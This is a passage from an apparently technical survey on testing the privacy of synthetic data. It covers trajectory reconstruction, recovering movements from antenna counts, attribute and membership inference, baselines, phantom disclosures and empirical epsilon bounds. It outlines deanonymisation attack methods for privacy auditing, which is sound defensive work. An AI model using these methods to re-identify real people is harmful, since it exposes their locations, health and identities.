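If the published trace is 5 km from the original on average and the reconstruction is 1.5 km away, the attack has cut the distance by 70%. On T-Drive, a dataset of Beijing taxi traces, the attack cut the distance by more than 68% at every ε up to 1 for both noise methods tested. Both methods protect single stops instead of whole traces, so they have the weakness described earlier.

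That result assumes an attacker who has unprotected traces from the same source and knows the noise method. When the attacker trained on a different dataset, the attack cut the average distance between corresponding points by about 40% to 61%. Even when the attacker didn't know the noise method, the attack cut this distance by over 60% in some settings.

The percentage cut alone is a poor measure of the danger to a person. With the simpler noise method and a small ε, the noise was sometimes so large that the published coordinates weren't valid latitudes and longitudes. An attacker who moved every stop to the centre of Beijing would also have achieved a large cut, without learning anything about a particular taxi. With ε = 100, the noisy traces were already very close to the originals, so the attack achieved its lowest cut, only about 30%, on the release that revealed the most.

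The same problem arises with blurring models. *SoK*, a later survey by the same group, ran RAoPT on the output of LSTM-TrajGAN and found cuts of over 20% on the Foursquare data and between 33% and 50% on GeoLife. These cuts are smaller than in the taxi results, but LSTM-TrajGAN's output was already much closer to the real locations. With the standard amount of training, its blurred stops on Foursquare were on average 838 m from the real ones. After ten times as much training, which took about 25 minutes, they were 183 m away, and the hour of every visit was correct. The training rewards the model for output that resembles its input, so it learns to ignore the random noise that is supposed to protect people. A tester should therefore report both distances in metres beside the cut.

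Like trajectory-user linking, the reduction in distance has no direct meaning for a generator that samples from pure noise. No synthetic trace is an altered version of a particular real one, so the formula's "original to protected" distance doesn't exist. The attack fails too, because its network learns from pairs of original and altered traces. A tester could pair each real trace with the closest synthetic one, but, as with tables, a larger release would shorten that distance even without a leak.

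### Recovering traces from counts

Phone companies often publish only the number of people near each antenna in each time slot. Xu, Tu and colleagues (2017), in *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, showed that such counts can still reveal individual movements. Their attack links the counts from one half-hour to the next:

1. At night, assume that people stay where they are, and match each person to the closest position in the next time slot.
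2. During the day, assume that people keep moving in the same direction at the same speed, and match each person to the position closest to where that would take them.
3. Join one day's traces to the next day's by matching those that visit the same places about equally often.

At every step, an algorithm chooses the one-to-one matching with the smallest total mismatch. Of the positions it recovered, 91% were correct on two weeks of data from 15,500 users of a phone app, and 73% were correct on one week of a phone operator's data from 100,000 people.

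These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how predictable the people were. The app's users spent 76% of their time at their most-visited antenna, so an attacker who guessed that antenna for the whole fortnight would have been right about three-quarters of the time. The operator's customers spent only 36% of their time at theirs, which makes the 73% more impressive. But when Xu and colleagues varied the size of the sample from the operator's data, accuracy fell from about 99% with 1,000 people to about 50% with 100,000, and the 50% is hard to reconcile with the 73%.

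The scoring is also generous to the attack, because the researchers paired each recovered trace with the most similar real one before counting correct positions, which an attacker couldn't do. The attacker would still have to work out whose trace it was, though this may be easy because over 95% of the recovered traces were unique in their two most-visited places, which are usually home and work.

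Replacing antennas with whole city districts raised accuracy from 73% to 89%, because someone's district is easier to guess than their street. But knowing a district reveals less about a person, and the share of traces that were unique in their two main places fell from 95% to 62%.

D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the attack in *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash* because the original paper had used private data and given few implementation details. On public data, the original method was right at most 41% of the time. They raised the best result to 54% on GeoLife and 32% on taxis in Porto by letting the attacker use people's routes from earlier days. They concluded that the 91% probably overstates what an attacker could do in practice.

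Their own data were far from ideal, since taxis drive at night, the GeoLife samples contained only 37 to 43 people, and they had to shift some GeoLife traces in time to make them overlap. But judging by Xu and colleagues' results, small samples should have made the attack easier, so sample size doesn't explain the lower accuracy.

This attack is relevant when a publisher releases counts alongside synthetic traces. Running it on counts of the synthetic traces would be pointless, because at best it would recover traces the attacker already has.

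### Completing a partly known trace

For location traces, the equivalent of the attack on tables starts with a few of the target's known stops. Suppose an attacker knows that the man in the invented Tuesday trace left his flat at 06:50 and was at his office at 08:30. The attacker could collect the synthetic traces that pass close to both places at those times and, for each later hour, guess that he was where most of those traces are. The attacker could instead train a model on the whole release to predict missing stops.

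The tester knows the real trace and can score the guesses directly. Three measures are useful:

- *Error in metres* is the average distance between the guessed and the real stops.
- *Share of stops* is the proportion of hidden stops that the attacker places correctly, for example in the right building or within 200 m.
- *Home or work found* records whether the attacker finds one of these two places without having known it beforehand.

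The measures can disagree about which attack is worse. The man's hidden stops are the mosque at 12:40, the clinic at 17:15 and his flat at 18:30. In the table, one attacker assumes that he stays at the office until he goes home, and another guesses the mosque and a gym (the distances are invented):

| Guesses for 12:40, 17:15 and 18:30 | Errors | Average error | Stops found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
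| Office, office, flat | 400 m, 900 m, 0 m | 433 m | 1 of 3 |
| Mosque, gym, flat | 0 m, 3,000 m, 0 m | 1,000 m | 2 of 3 |

The attacker with the smaller average error has learned nothing new, while the other has learned the man's religion. Both also get credit for the flat, which they already knew. A fair test would leave out places the attacker already knew, reducing the scores to 0 of 2 and 1 of 2. The tester could also use the weighting applied to tables, so that finding a place few people visit counts for more than finding the central station.

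Few studies have tried anything like this on fully synthetic traces. *Designing a Location Trace Anonymization Contest* (Murakami, Arai and colleagues, 2021) describes the closest model. Each team received the traces of 2,000 invented people in Tokyo, with a position every half-hour from 8:00 to 18:00 for 20 days, on a grid of 1,024 cells. The team altered the traces, and the organisers shuffled them and removed the names. The other teams then tried to work out who had made each trace and, in a task called *trace inference*, where every person had really been.

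The attackers had *reference traces*, which recorded the same people on 20 other days, but not the original traces. This assumption is sensible because an attacker who already knew the whole trace would have nothing left to infer. The organisers scored trace inference by the size of the attackers' errors and kept the result of the strongest attack.

Murakami and colleagues included trace inference because a release can hide who made each trace and still reveal where people went. Suppose a publisher has traces from Ann, Bea and Carl. It changes Ann's trace into an exact copy of Bea's original, Bea's into a copy of Carl's, and Carl's into a copy of Ann's, then replaces the names with numbers. An attacker who recognises Ann's movements will link them to the wrong number every time, so the release gets a perfect score on a linking test. But all three real traces are in the release, and the attacker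 can still recover them. Trajectory-user linking, the score used in the LSTM-TrajGAN paper, also fails to detect this leak.

In the contest, methods that resisted trace inference also resisted attempts to identify people, provided the traces were properly shuffled. This supports testing reconstruction first. However, every trace in the contest was an altered copy of one person's trace. The organisers used a generator only to invent the "real" people, so that teams couldn't look up the originals in a public dataset. The results therefore don't show how well trace inference works against a fully synthetic release.

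A tester could still copy the design by training the generator on one month of people's traces, giving the attacker the same people's traces from another month, and scoring how well the attacker reconstructs the first month. A person's home and office rarely change from month to month, so an attacker could guess many of the stops without seeing the synthetic data.

Du, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *LDPTrace*, tested a fully synthetic release against an attacker who knows part of a trace. Their generator collects noisy movement statistics from people's devices, with ε = 1, and creates synthetic traces from them. The attacker knows the part of a person's trace that lies in the city centre and looks for synthetic traces that resemble it there. The researchers counted a person as safe if more than a set number of synthetic traces matched, and varied that number from two to ten. By this measure,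 more than 88% of people were safe in simulated traffic data for Oldenburg, Germany.

This test counts matches without checking what the attacker learns from them. If 11 synthetic traces match the man's morning and all 11 continue to the same clinic, the test classifies him as safe even though the attacker has found the clinic. If only one trace matches and it continues to a place he has never visited, the test classifies him as exposed even though the attacker has learned something false.

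A good result was also likely because the release contained half a million traces, as many as the original data, on a grid of only 36 cells. It would be surprising if most people didn't have more than ten matches. The experiment provides some reassurance that individuals don't stand out in the release, but it doesn't measure how many places an attacker could recover.

### Reconstruction and membership pick out different people

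Golob and colleagues checked whether a tester can safely skip reconstruction when the membership tests have gone well. They turned reconstruction into a membership attack by running it on each record and using its success as the membership score, on the theory that a generator captures its own training records better than others.

For whole releases, the two approaches mostly agreed. On Adult, the distance to the closest synthetic row identified TabDDPM's members with an AUC of 0.77, and reconstruction identified them with an AUC of 0.62. For MST, both AUCs were close to 0.5 at every ε used.

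The two attacks agreed much less about individuals. Golob and colleagues ranked 10,000 members of TabDDPM's training data by each attack's score. Of these, 3,269 fell in the more exposed half of one ranking and the less exposed half of the other. About 5,000 would have done so if the rankings had been unrelated.

Some of this disagreement must be noise. An attack with an AUC of 0.62 ranks individuals unreliably, and two unreliable rankings would differ even if they measured the same risk. Better evidence that the attacks measure different risks is that they flagged different kinds of people. Those whom only the distance attack flagged mostly had typical known attributes, rare hidden values and an almost exact copy in the release. Only 2% of them were among the most unusual 10% of people by known attributes, compared with 19% of those whom only reconstruction flagged. The people in the reconstruction-only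 group were also more often women or members of racial minorities, and the release contained no copy of their records.

A distance attack could therefore miss the man from Harbour if no synthetic row were very close to his. Reconstruction needs only the released data and a random forest, so there is little reason to leave it out of a privacy test of tabular data.

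## Baselines: what an attacker could guess without the person's record

An attacker who uses a synthetic table of occupations to predict the sex of construction workers can be right 98% of the time by always answering "male". Francis and Wagner (2025) use this example in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* to show that a success rate means little without a *baseline*, the success rate the attack would have had if the generator had never used the target's record. Testers can only estimate the baseline, and they may block a harmless release if their estimate is too low or miss a leak if it is too high.

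### Trivial guesses

For each hidden column, Golob and colleagues tried the simplest estimates, which need no attack: answering with the most common value in the release, drawing a random value from the released column, and copying that column row by row, so that the tenth person got the tenth row's value. In the earlier example of 90 mild and 10 severe patients, a random draw is right for about 82% of patients (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 90% for always answering "mild", but both methods get a weighted score of 50%.

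Copying the synthetic row in the same position as the person's record normally does no better than the other two guesses, because the tenth synthetic row is unrelated to the tenth person. But on a version of the Adult data protected by rank swapping, copying scored 49.3%, against 10.5% for the other two guesses. Rank swapping had left most columns unchanged, so copying them returned the real values. The check is easy and worth running on any release whose origin is unclear.

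For a location trace, a trivial guess might be the busiest place in the city at that hour or the target's last known place. The last known place is hard to improve on over short gaps, since someone at the office at 10:00 is probably still there at 10:30. An attack that recovers 90% of half-hourly positions may therefore be little better than this guess.

A baseline is too low if it ignores what the attacker already knows. For example, guessing a person's sex without using their occupation is right about 50% of the time, so an attack that infers the sex of construction workers seems to reveal a lot. Using the occupation raises the baseline for construction workers to 98%, and the apparent leak disappears.

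The US Census Bureau had this problem with its own published tables. According to Francis and Wagner, John Abowd of the Bureau reported in 2019 that an attack on tables from the 2010 census correctly reconstructed the records of 46% of the population. In 2021, Ruggles and Van Riper got similar results by assigning attributes at random from national statistics. Abowd then reported that an attacker who knew people's age, sex and census block could infer their race or ethnicity, but Francis did better by predicting the block's majority group for everyone in it.

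In a revised analysis in 2023, the Bureau excluded everyone who belonged to their block's majority. Among the rest, its attack could pick out 0.3% of the population and be correct for 95% of them. The better baseline removed most of the apparent leak, and the remainder affected people who differed from their neighbours.

### The same attack on holdout people

*A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2022) presents Anonymeter, an open-source tool that compares each attack with two baselines, one of which is random guessing. If an attack does no better than random guessing, Anonymeter marks the result as void instead of reporting zero risk, because the attacker may have known too little about the targets or the release may have been misleading.

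The other baseline is the same attack on *controls*, real people from the holdout. The attacker uses the same release and the same kind of known facts. Anonymeter combines the two success rates into a *control-adjusted risk*:

risk = (success on members − success on controls) / (1 − success on controls).

If the attack is right about 60% of members and 55% of controls, the risk is 0.05/0.45, or about 11%. Without the members' records, the attacker would have been wrong about 45 of every 100 members, and the release corrects five of those 45 errors. The 11% is also the share of members whose secret the release fully reveals, if the attack does no better on the other members than on controls.

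The same five-point gap gives a higher risk when the baseline is higher. Success rates of 15% and 10% give a risk of about 6%, while 95% and 90% give 50%. A high baseline also magnifies chance differences between the two groups. Tapre measured success rates of 38% to 53% on controls for attacks that infer attributes or link two partial records of the same person, and at those rates a precise test needs thousands of people in each group.

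The two groups must also be the same size for some attacks. Anonymeter's *singling-out* attack makes guesses such as "exactly one person in the data is a man of 65 in this postcode". Suppose a description fits one person in 10,000. By chance alone, exactly one person fits it about 37% of the time among 10,000 members, but only 9% of the time among 1,000 controls. The formula would give a risk of about 30% even with no leak. Giomi and colleagues correct for this by modelling how the success rate depends on group size.

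The choice of baseline can reverse a study's conclusion. In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin and concluded that the model exposed patients. Francis and Wagner point out that the attack did 22% better than guessing from how common each value was, but only 3% better than it did on patients held out of the training data. Fredrikson and colleagues had run the held-out test themselves but did not recognise it as the better baseline.

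### Baselines from real data

Francis and Wagner want an even stricter test. An attack on controls relies on the released data, which usually distort the population's patterns, so it may understate how much those patterns can predict. They instead fit the best predictor they can find to the original data without the target's record. If that predictor can guess the hidden value, they don't count the guess as a privacy loss.

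This baseline assumes the attacker holds the original data, which no real attacker does. As a result, the measured leak could be zero even if the release let strangers make accurate guesses that were impossible before.

Their method also lets the attacker answer only when confident, since an attacker can fail on most people and still be nearly certain about a few. On moderately anonymised data, it flagged over 25% of attacks as risky that the older approach had labelled safe. A higher baseline can only lower the measured leak, so the extra detections must come from looking at confident guesses.

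*Neighborhood Watch* (2026) trains one simple predictor on the synthetic rows and another on auxiliary data (other real records), then reports the percentage of columns on which the synthetic rows gave better predictions. This needs no access to the original data beyond the targets. But a column counts the same whether the synthetic rows improve the prediction by a fraction of a point or by 30 points, so a tester should report the margins too.

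### How much reconstruction is memorisation?

Golob and colleagues used holdout people to separate memorisation from knowledge of the population. They fitted each method to 1,000 rows of the Adult data and gave the attacker every column except the one recording whether the person had a high or low income. The scores average three attacks, and guessing scores 50%. The table's last column shows the results after applying Giomi and colleagues' formula.

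| Method | Members | Non-members | Gap in points | Control-adjusted risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell suppression | 92.8% | 72.8% | 20.0 | 74% |
| Rank swapping | 81.4% | 68.3% | 13.1 | 41% |
| TabDDPM | 86.4% | 72.9% | 13.5 | 50% |
| Synthpop | 73.7% | 72.1% | 1.6 | 6% |
| TVAE | 63.3% | 63.4% | −0.1 | 0% |
| MST, ε = 1 | 54.9% | 54.7% | 0.2 | 0% |

The attack on Synthpop beats guessing by about 24 points when inferring members' incomes, but it does almost as well on people whose records Synthpop never saw. The difference between the two groups, the memorisation gap, is 1.6 points and not statistically significant. TabDDPM reveals about as much as Synthpop about non-members, but its memorisation gap is eight times as large. Most of the other generators, including CTGAN, have gaps close to zero, as Synthpop does.

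The attack with the highest success rate was not the best at detecting memorisation. In a related experiment on 1,000 Adult rows, averaged over all the methods, a neural network predicted members' incomes with a score of 70.1% and a gap of 2.5 points. An attack that copies the answer from the closest synthetic rows scored 63.7%, but its gap was 5.3 points, probably because close copies affect it more than they affect a network that learns general patterns. Testers should compute the gap for every attack, not only for the one that does best on members.

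The gap is also an average. Golob and colleagues acknowledge that it can hide a few people whose records were memorised, so a small gap doesn't show that everyone is safe.

### Phantom disclosures

Synthetic data can match a real person by chance, as the made-up John Smith did in the school example. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) calls such matches *phantom disclosures*. The paper is about synthetic text, where the problem is easy to see. A model that has learned the format of phone numbers and a common area code will sometimes generate a number that belongs to a real person.

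Researchers flipped a coin to decide whether each document in a finance dataset went into the training set or the holdout. They trained a small language model on the training set, generated 100,000 synthetic documents and searched them for personal details that appeared in only one original document. They found 763 matches, 492 from training documents and 271 from the holdout.

The 271 matches, about 36% of the total, must be phantoms because the model had not trained on those documents. The true share of phantoms is probably higher. The coin split the documents evenly, so about 271 of the 492 training matches should also have occurred by chance, leaving roughly 221 that training can explain. A tester with no holdout would have counted all 492 as leaks.

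To check that the excess isn't luck, Amin and colleagues consider a generator that ignores its training data. Coin flips would then decide which of the 763 matches fell in the training set, so about 381 should land there. The margin for luck depends on how the matches cluster. If one document's name, phone number and account number all appear in the release, they count as three matches but depend on a single coin flip. The margin would be about 34 if each match came from a different document, but the clustering in the finance data raises it to about 42. The test therefore rejects pure chance once the training set has about 423 matches, and it had 492.

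A version of the model trained with differential privacy at ε = 10 produced only 26 matches, 15 from the training set and 11 from the holdout, which is consistent with chance. But with so few matches, the test could detect a leak only if at least 21 came from the training set, so it could easily have missed a small one.

A low raw count can also mislead, because most of the matches may be real leaks. When Amin and colleagues asked a Gemini model to rewrite documents from another dataset without personal information, they found only 121 matches. Of these, 116 came from the training set and five from the holdout, so nearly all were real leaks.

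Some holdout matches may come from the language model's pretraining on web data. Amin and colleagues count these as phantoms too, because they want to measure the added risk from the organisation's own data. This is reasonable for judging the extra training, but a person whose phone number appears in the release may not care where the model learned it.

### Attackers who never look at the release

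Controls give a fair baseline only if they resemble the members. Das and colleagues tested this with blind attacks, described earlier, which try to tell members from non-members without using the model. The table gives some of their other results:

| Data | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Scientific preprints, all earlier months against March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
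| Scientific preprints, February against March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Books known to be in a training set against books from 2023 on | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |

For the first set of preprints, the blind attack flagged any paper that cited only work from before 2022. It produced no false positives, because none of the March 2023 papers in the test cited only work that old.

Blind attacks also need careful splits. The classifier for the last row could learn an author's habits from one book and use them to classify another. When Das and colleagues put all of each author's books on the same side of the split, its AUC fell to 0.803, still far above chance.

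A tester can adapt the blind model from *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* to a synthetic release. The tester fits the generator to a third group of people, which includes none of the members or non-members, to produce a decoy release. The tester then runs the same attack on the decoy, keeping the original member and non-member labels. If the attack flags 9% of the members at a 1% false positive rate on the real release and 8% on the decoy, there is little evidence of a leak.

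### What other people's movements predict

An attacker can often guess a missing stop in a person's location trace without any released data about that person. *Road Network-Aware Personalized Trajectory Protection with Differential Privacy under Spatiotemporal Correlations* (2025) assumes an attacker who uses public tracking, check-ins or statistics to estimate where a person is likely to be. A tester can build a similar baseline from other people's traces and a road map.

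Suppose an attacker knows that the man in the invented Tuesday trace was back at his office at 16:45 and at his flat by 18:30, and wants to know where he was at 17:15. The map rules out the stadium, which is 50 minutes from the office. For each remaining district x, the model multiplies two frequencies from other people's traces:

p(x) ∝ p(x at 17:15 | office at 16:45) × p(flat's district at 18:30 | x at 17:15).

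| District at 17:15 | Share who go there from the office | Share who then reach the flat's district | Product | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office | 50% | 10% | 5.0% | 50% |
| Station | 30% | 10% | 3.0% | 30% |
| Shops | 15% | 8% | 1.2% | 12% |
| Clinic | 5% | 16% | 0.8% | 8% |

The model predicts that he stayed at the office and gives the clinic a probability of only 8%. If 60% of the synthetic traces that match his known stops are at the clinic at 17:15, the attacker has learned something new from the release. To find out whether the pattern comes from him or from other people, the tester can refit the generator without his trace and see whether the share falls back towards 8%.

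Over many people, the choice of baseline can change the result completely. Suppose an attack on the release finds 50% of members' hidden stops. The table applies the control-adjusted formula with four different baselines (the numbers are invented):

| Baseline | Stops found | Adjusted risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Busiest place in the city | 15% | 41% |
| Last known place | 40% | 17% |
| Mobility model | 45% | 9% |
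| Same attack on holdout people | 47% | 6% |

The mobility model estimates what the attacker could have guessed without the release, and the last row estimates what they could have guessed from a release that left out the members. The tester should build the mobility model from people who are neither members nor controls, so that the members' and controls' own routines don't leak into the baseline. If the attacker has the target's traces from another month, the baseline should use them too.

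### Does population inference count as a leak?

Measuring an attacker's excess success over a holdout assumes that what the attacker learns about people in general is not a leak. Dwork defended this view in *The Promise of Differential Privacy* with the example of smoking and cancer, but researchers still disagree about it.

*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a 2021 letter by Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, defends differential privacy against a study by Kenny and colleagues. The study predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions seemed as accurate with the Census Bureau's new differentially private data as with the older data, so Kenny and colleagues doubted that the new data protected everyone's privacy.

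The letter replies that the predictions come from a statistical link between names, places and ethnicity. The prediction for a person changes if she moves house, so it reveals nothing about her own census answers. Treating such a prediction as a leak would "define science to be a privacy attack".

The letter's treatment of baselines is less careful elsewhere. It describes the Bureau's 2010 protection as "roughly equivalent to publishing nearly three quarters of the responses", but does not estimate how many responses an attacker could have guessed without the census.

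There is wide support for counting only an attacker's gain over the baseline as a privacy loss. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) criticises older methods that compare an attacker's knowledge before and after a release, because they treat every general finding as a violation. For *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (2025), Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues surveyed a panel of privacy experts over three rounds. The panel strongly agreed that attribute disclosure is meaningful only for members and that harm to other people "requires a broader ethical framework".

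Critics reply that a correct inference can hurt someone whether or not the generator used their record. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2012) argue in *Inferential or Differential* that differential privacy does not provide *inferential privacy*, which covers what other people's records reveal about a person. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, study how much an attacker can still learn this way from differentially private answers. Golob and colleagues recommend reporting the memorisation gap but also defend the raw reconstruction score because it measures what an attacker learns about a person.

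*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) acknowledges that an inference from public facts might feel like a privacy harm to someone who didn't know what those facts could reveal. It also gives the example of genetic data, where one person's genome contains information about close relatives. Such overlap between relatives can distort the test. If a generator memorises a woman's genetic record and her brother is in the holdout, the attack also does better on him, which shrinks the gap between its success on training records and on holdout records. The tester should keep families on the same side of the split, as with repeat visits by one patient.

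Other proposed measures fall between these positions. *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (2026) compares how well an attacker can predict sensitive facts about unknown people before and after a release, and shows that a guarantee based on this measure neither implies differential privacy nor follows from it. *Enforcing Demographic Coherence* (2025) considers the harm predictions do, for example when an advertising system sorts people into audiences, but counts only harm that comes from being in the dataset.

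The disagreement matters because the two kinds of harm need different remedies. A better generator can reduce memorisation without making the data less useful. To stop an insurer learning that elderly patients from Harbour tend to be severely ill, the clinic would have to remove the pattern, leave out a column or not publish. A tester can report success on holdout people as well as the gap, since the same run produces both. If the gap is zero, the generator is not at fault, but success on holdout people shows whether the release could still hurt someone.

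In *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?*, Snoke (2026) points out that a table covering a whole population, such as a census, has no natural holdout because nobody outside it can serve as a control. Fitting the generator to a sample would leave some people out as controls, but the release would no longer stand in for the full population table. Francis and Wagner's baseline still works because it removes only one person at a time.

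Snoke argues that publishers of such data must decide openly which inferences are acceptable. The decision might depend on the size of the group, the harm an inference could do or how much people in the group differ, though Snoke offers these as ideas, not recommendations. Judging by group size, the publisher of a birth registry might accept an inference about 20,000 mothers but reject one about three.

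## Turning attack results into a score

A tester usually has to reduce the attack results to one number, and the choice of metric can make the same leak look trivial or severe. Suppose a hospital fits a generator to 10,000 patient records and releases synthetic data containing exact copies of 300 of them and no trace of the other 9,700. An attack gives the 300 copied patients its highest scores and ranks everyone else at random, including 10,000 people in the holdout. Anyone who runs the attack can identify those 300 patients with certainty.

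### One leak, five numbers

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0.5 | 0.515 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01 | 3.97% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.001 | 3.10% |
| Lower bound on ε, from 1% FPR | ln(3.97 / 1) | 1.4 |
| Lower bound on ε, from 0.1% FPR | ln(3.10 / 0.1) | 3.4 |

As in the earlier example of five exposed members, the AUC looks like chance because it averages 300 certain results with 9,700 random guesses. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argued for reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate instead. The AUC can also overstate how well an attack works. In *ImpMIA* (2025), two attacks on an image classifier both had an AUC of about 0.81, but one did badly at low false positive rates.

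A TPR of 3.97% is about four times what guessing would give, but sounds small. At this threshold the attacker flags 397 members, and the 300 certain cases are mixed with 97 lucky guesses. With a stricter threshold that flags nobody in the holdout, the attacker would still find all 300.

The size of the holdout limits how strict the threshold can be. With 500 holdout records, one false positive means an FPR of 0.2%, so the tester cannot measure a rate of 0.1%. *Membership Inference Attacks fueled by Few-Short Learning to detect privacy leakage* (2025) makes this point and warns that a tiny TPR can wrongly suggest a negligible leak, since any TPR above zero reveals at least one member. A TPR above zero only reveals a member if the attack flags no non-members, because random guesses also hit some members.

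The last two rows of the table rearrange the limit that differential privacy sets on attacks (TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR, leaving out δ) to estimate ε:

ε ≥ ln(TPR / FPR).

Testers call the result an *empirical epsilon* and compare it with the ε that the publisher claims. If the publisher claims an ε of 1 and an attack reliably shows at least 1.4, the guarantee does not hold. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) also uses the mirror-image formula for an attacker who is sure that someone was not in the data, and reports the higher of the two bounds.

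The hospital generator's true ε is infinite because it copies those 300 records whenever they are in the table. The lower bound of 1.4 is valid, but it is much lower than the true value because a threshold at 1% FPR mixes the copied patients with ordinary ones. A reader could easily mistake it for the actual level of protection.

The right measure depends on the purpose of the test. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends balanced accuracy when false positives and false negatives are equally serious. For copyright enforcement, where missing a member is the more serious error, it recommends the share of non-members that the attack correctly identifies while missing very few members.

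### Precision depends on the prior

An attacker wants to know how likely it is that a flagged person really is a member. This probability, the *precision*, depends on the *prior* p, the share of members among the people the attacker tests:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

If an attack has a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 1%, and half of the candidates are members, 91% of the people it flags are members. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, precision falls to about 9%, because out of 10,000 candidates the attack flags 10 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 others.

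Flagging someone multiplies the odds that they are a member by TPR/FPR, which is 10 in this example. To go from a prior of 1% to a precision of 95%, an attacker needs a ratio of about 1,900. Differential privacy limits the ratio to e^ε, so with ε = 1 an attacker who starts at 1% can reach a precision of at most 2.7%.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, use the prior to argue that researchers overrate membership inference. They reviewed 13 attacks on classifiers, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. They called an attack reliable if its precision was at least 95% when one candidate in ten was a member (a prior of 10%), and only 16 of the 61 combinations qualified. The precision of one early attack fell from 97% on a balanced test to 78% at the 10% prior. They conclude that membership inference is a weak threat under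 realistic conditions, and that organisations add more noise than they need because they use it as their main measure of privacy.

Their criticism of balanced tests is fair, but no single prior is realistic for every attacker. An insurer checking everyone in a city against the clinic's release would have a prior well below 10%, while a neighbour who has seen the 71-year-old from Harbour walk into the clinic would have a much higher one. A precision of 78% would also be enough for many harmful decisions, such as an insurer refusing cover. For the 300 copied patients in the hospital example, precision is 100% with any prior, because no non-member scores as high.

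Precision depends on the prior used in the test, so reporting precision alone ties the result to that prior. It is better to report TPR and FPR, so that readers can calculate precision for the prior of the attacker they have in mind.

### Pass marks

Some early privacy scores came with a fixed pass mark. Mendelevitch and Lesh (2021), in *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data*, proposed several and demonstrated them on the generator sold by their company, Syntegra. For membership inference, they split the real records into two equal halves, fitted the generator to one, and flagged people whose closest synthetic record was within a chosen distance. Their score is

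risk = (precision − 0.5) × 2,

measured at the first distance that flags at least half of the members. They consider a score below 0.2 to be a very low risk.

To flag half of the members in the hospital example, the attacker must flag the 300 copied patients and 4,700 others. This also flags about 48% of the holdout, so precision is 50.8% and the score is 0.016. Much worse leaks can still score below 0.2. A score of 0.2 corresponds to a precision of 60%, which an attack reaches when it identifies a quarter of the members with certainty and guesses on the rest. A release could therefore fully expose just under 2,500 of the 10,000 patients and still count as very low risk.

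Under another of their pass marks, a release passes if fewer than 1% of the real records both appear in it unchanged and belong to a group of five or fewer similar people. The hospital's release would fail if its copied patients were that unusual, because they make up 3% of the table. But in one of the four datasets they used, which contains 1,072,173 breast cancer patients, the limit would allow more than 10,000 such copies.

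They also proposed a statistical test whose starting hypothesis is that the attacker's accuracy differs from 50%, with the release passing if the test rejects it. No ordinary test can do this, because a sample can never rule out a tiny difference from 50%. Researchers sometimes do the reverse and pass a release because they found no significant difference, which makes it easier to pass with a smaller test. The sound method is to set a tolerance around 50% in advance and pass the release only if the whole confidence interval lies within it.

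### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

The true ε has to hold for every possible set of releases, but each attack tests only one set, the releases for which it answers "member". Adding an attack to the collection can therefore raise the estimate if it is stronger than the others, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

Amin and colleagues provide a clear example. For their test of documents rewritten by a Gemini model, they estimated ε with three attacks that looked for different kinds of match between a real document and the release. A fourth, older method plants artificial records in the training data and looks for traces of them. The table shows the lower bounds on ε for three of the datasets:

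| Dataset | Personal details | Copied phrases | Similar meaning | Planted records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance documents | 0 | 2.04 | 0.25 | 1.77 |
| New York Times comments | 0 | 0.65 | 5.28 | 0.09 |
| Tweets | 0 | 1.29 | 5.01 | 0.16 |

A tester who searched only for personal details would have reported an ε of 0 for the tweets. Searching for similar meaning shows that ε is at least 5, because the model had reworded the tweets but kept their content. The same search found little in the finance documents, where the main leak was copied phrases.

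A failed attack can be less informative than a weak one. In *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation*, Zuo, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran a shadow-model attack on four standard generators and on differentially private versions of two of them. Its accuracy across six financial tables was between 41% and 55%, and it did no better against generators without privacy noise than against those with ε = 1. Most often, their classifier gave the same answer for every release, so it was right half the time whatever the generator did. They concluded that the attack's success rate was not a reliable substitute for the formal guarantee.

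*Synth-MIA* describes the best result from its library of attacks as an exact bound on leakage, assuming the attacker can use only those attacks, but real attackers can use others.

### Error bars

The formula ln(TPR / FPR) can also give a high ε by luck. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) describes an attack that flags one member and no non-members. The FPR is zero, so the formula gives an infinite ε. Two more trials could add one false positive and one missed member, and the formula would then give zero.

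Testers use *Clopper-Pearson* intervals to find the lowest TPR and highest FPR reasonably compatible with the counts, then put those rates into the formula for ε. Suppose an attack flags 100 of 1,000 members and 10 of 1,000 non-members. The simple estimate of ε is ln(10%/1%), or 2.3. With 95% confidence, the TPR is at least 8.2% and the FPR at most 1.8%, so the lower bound on ε is ln(8.2%/1.8%), or 1.5.

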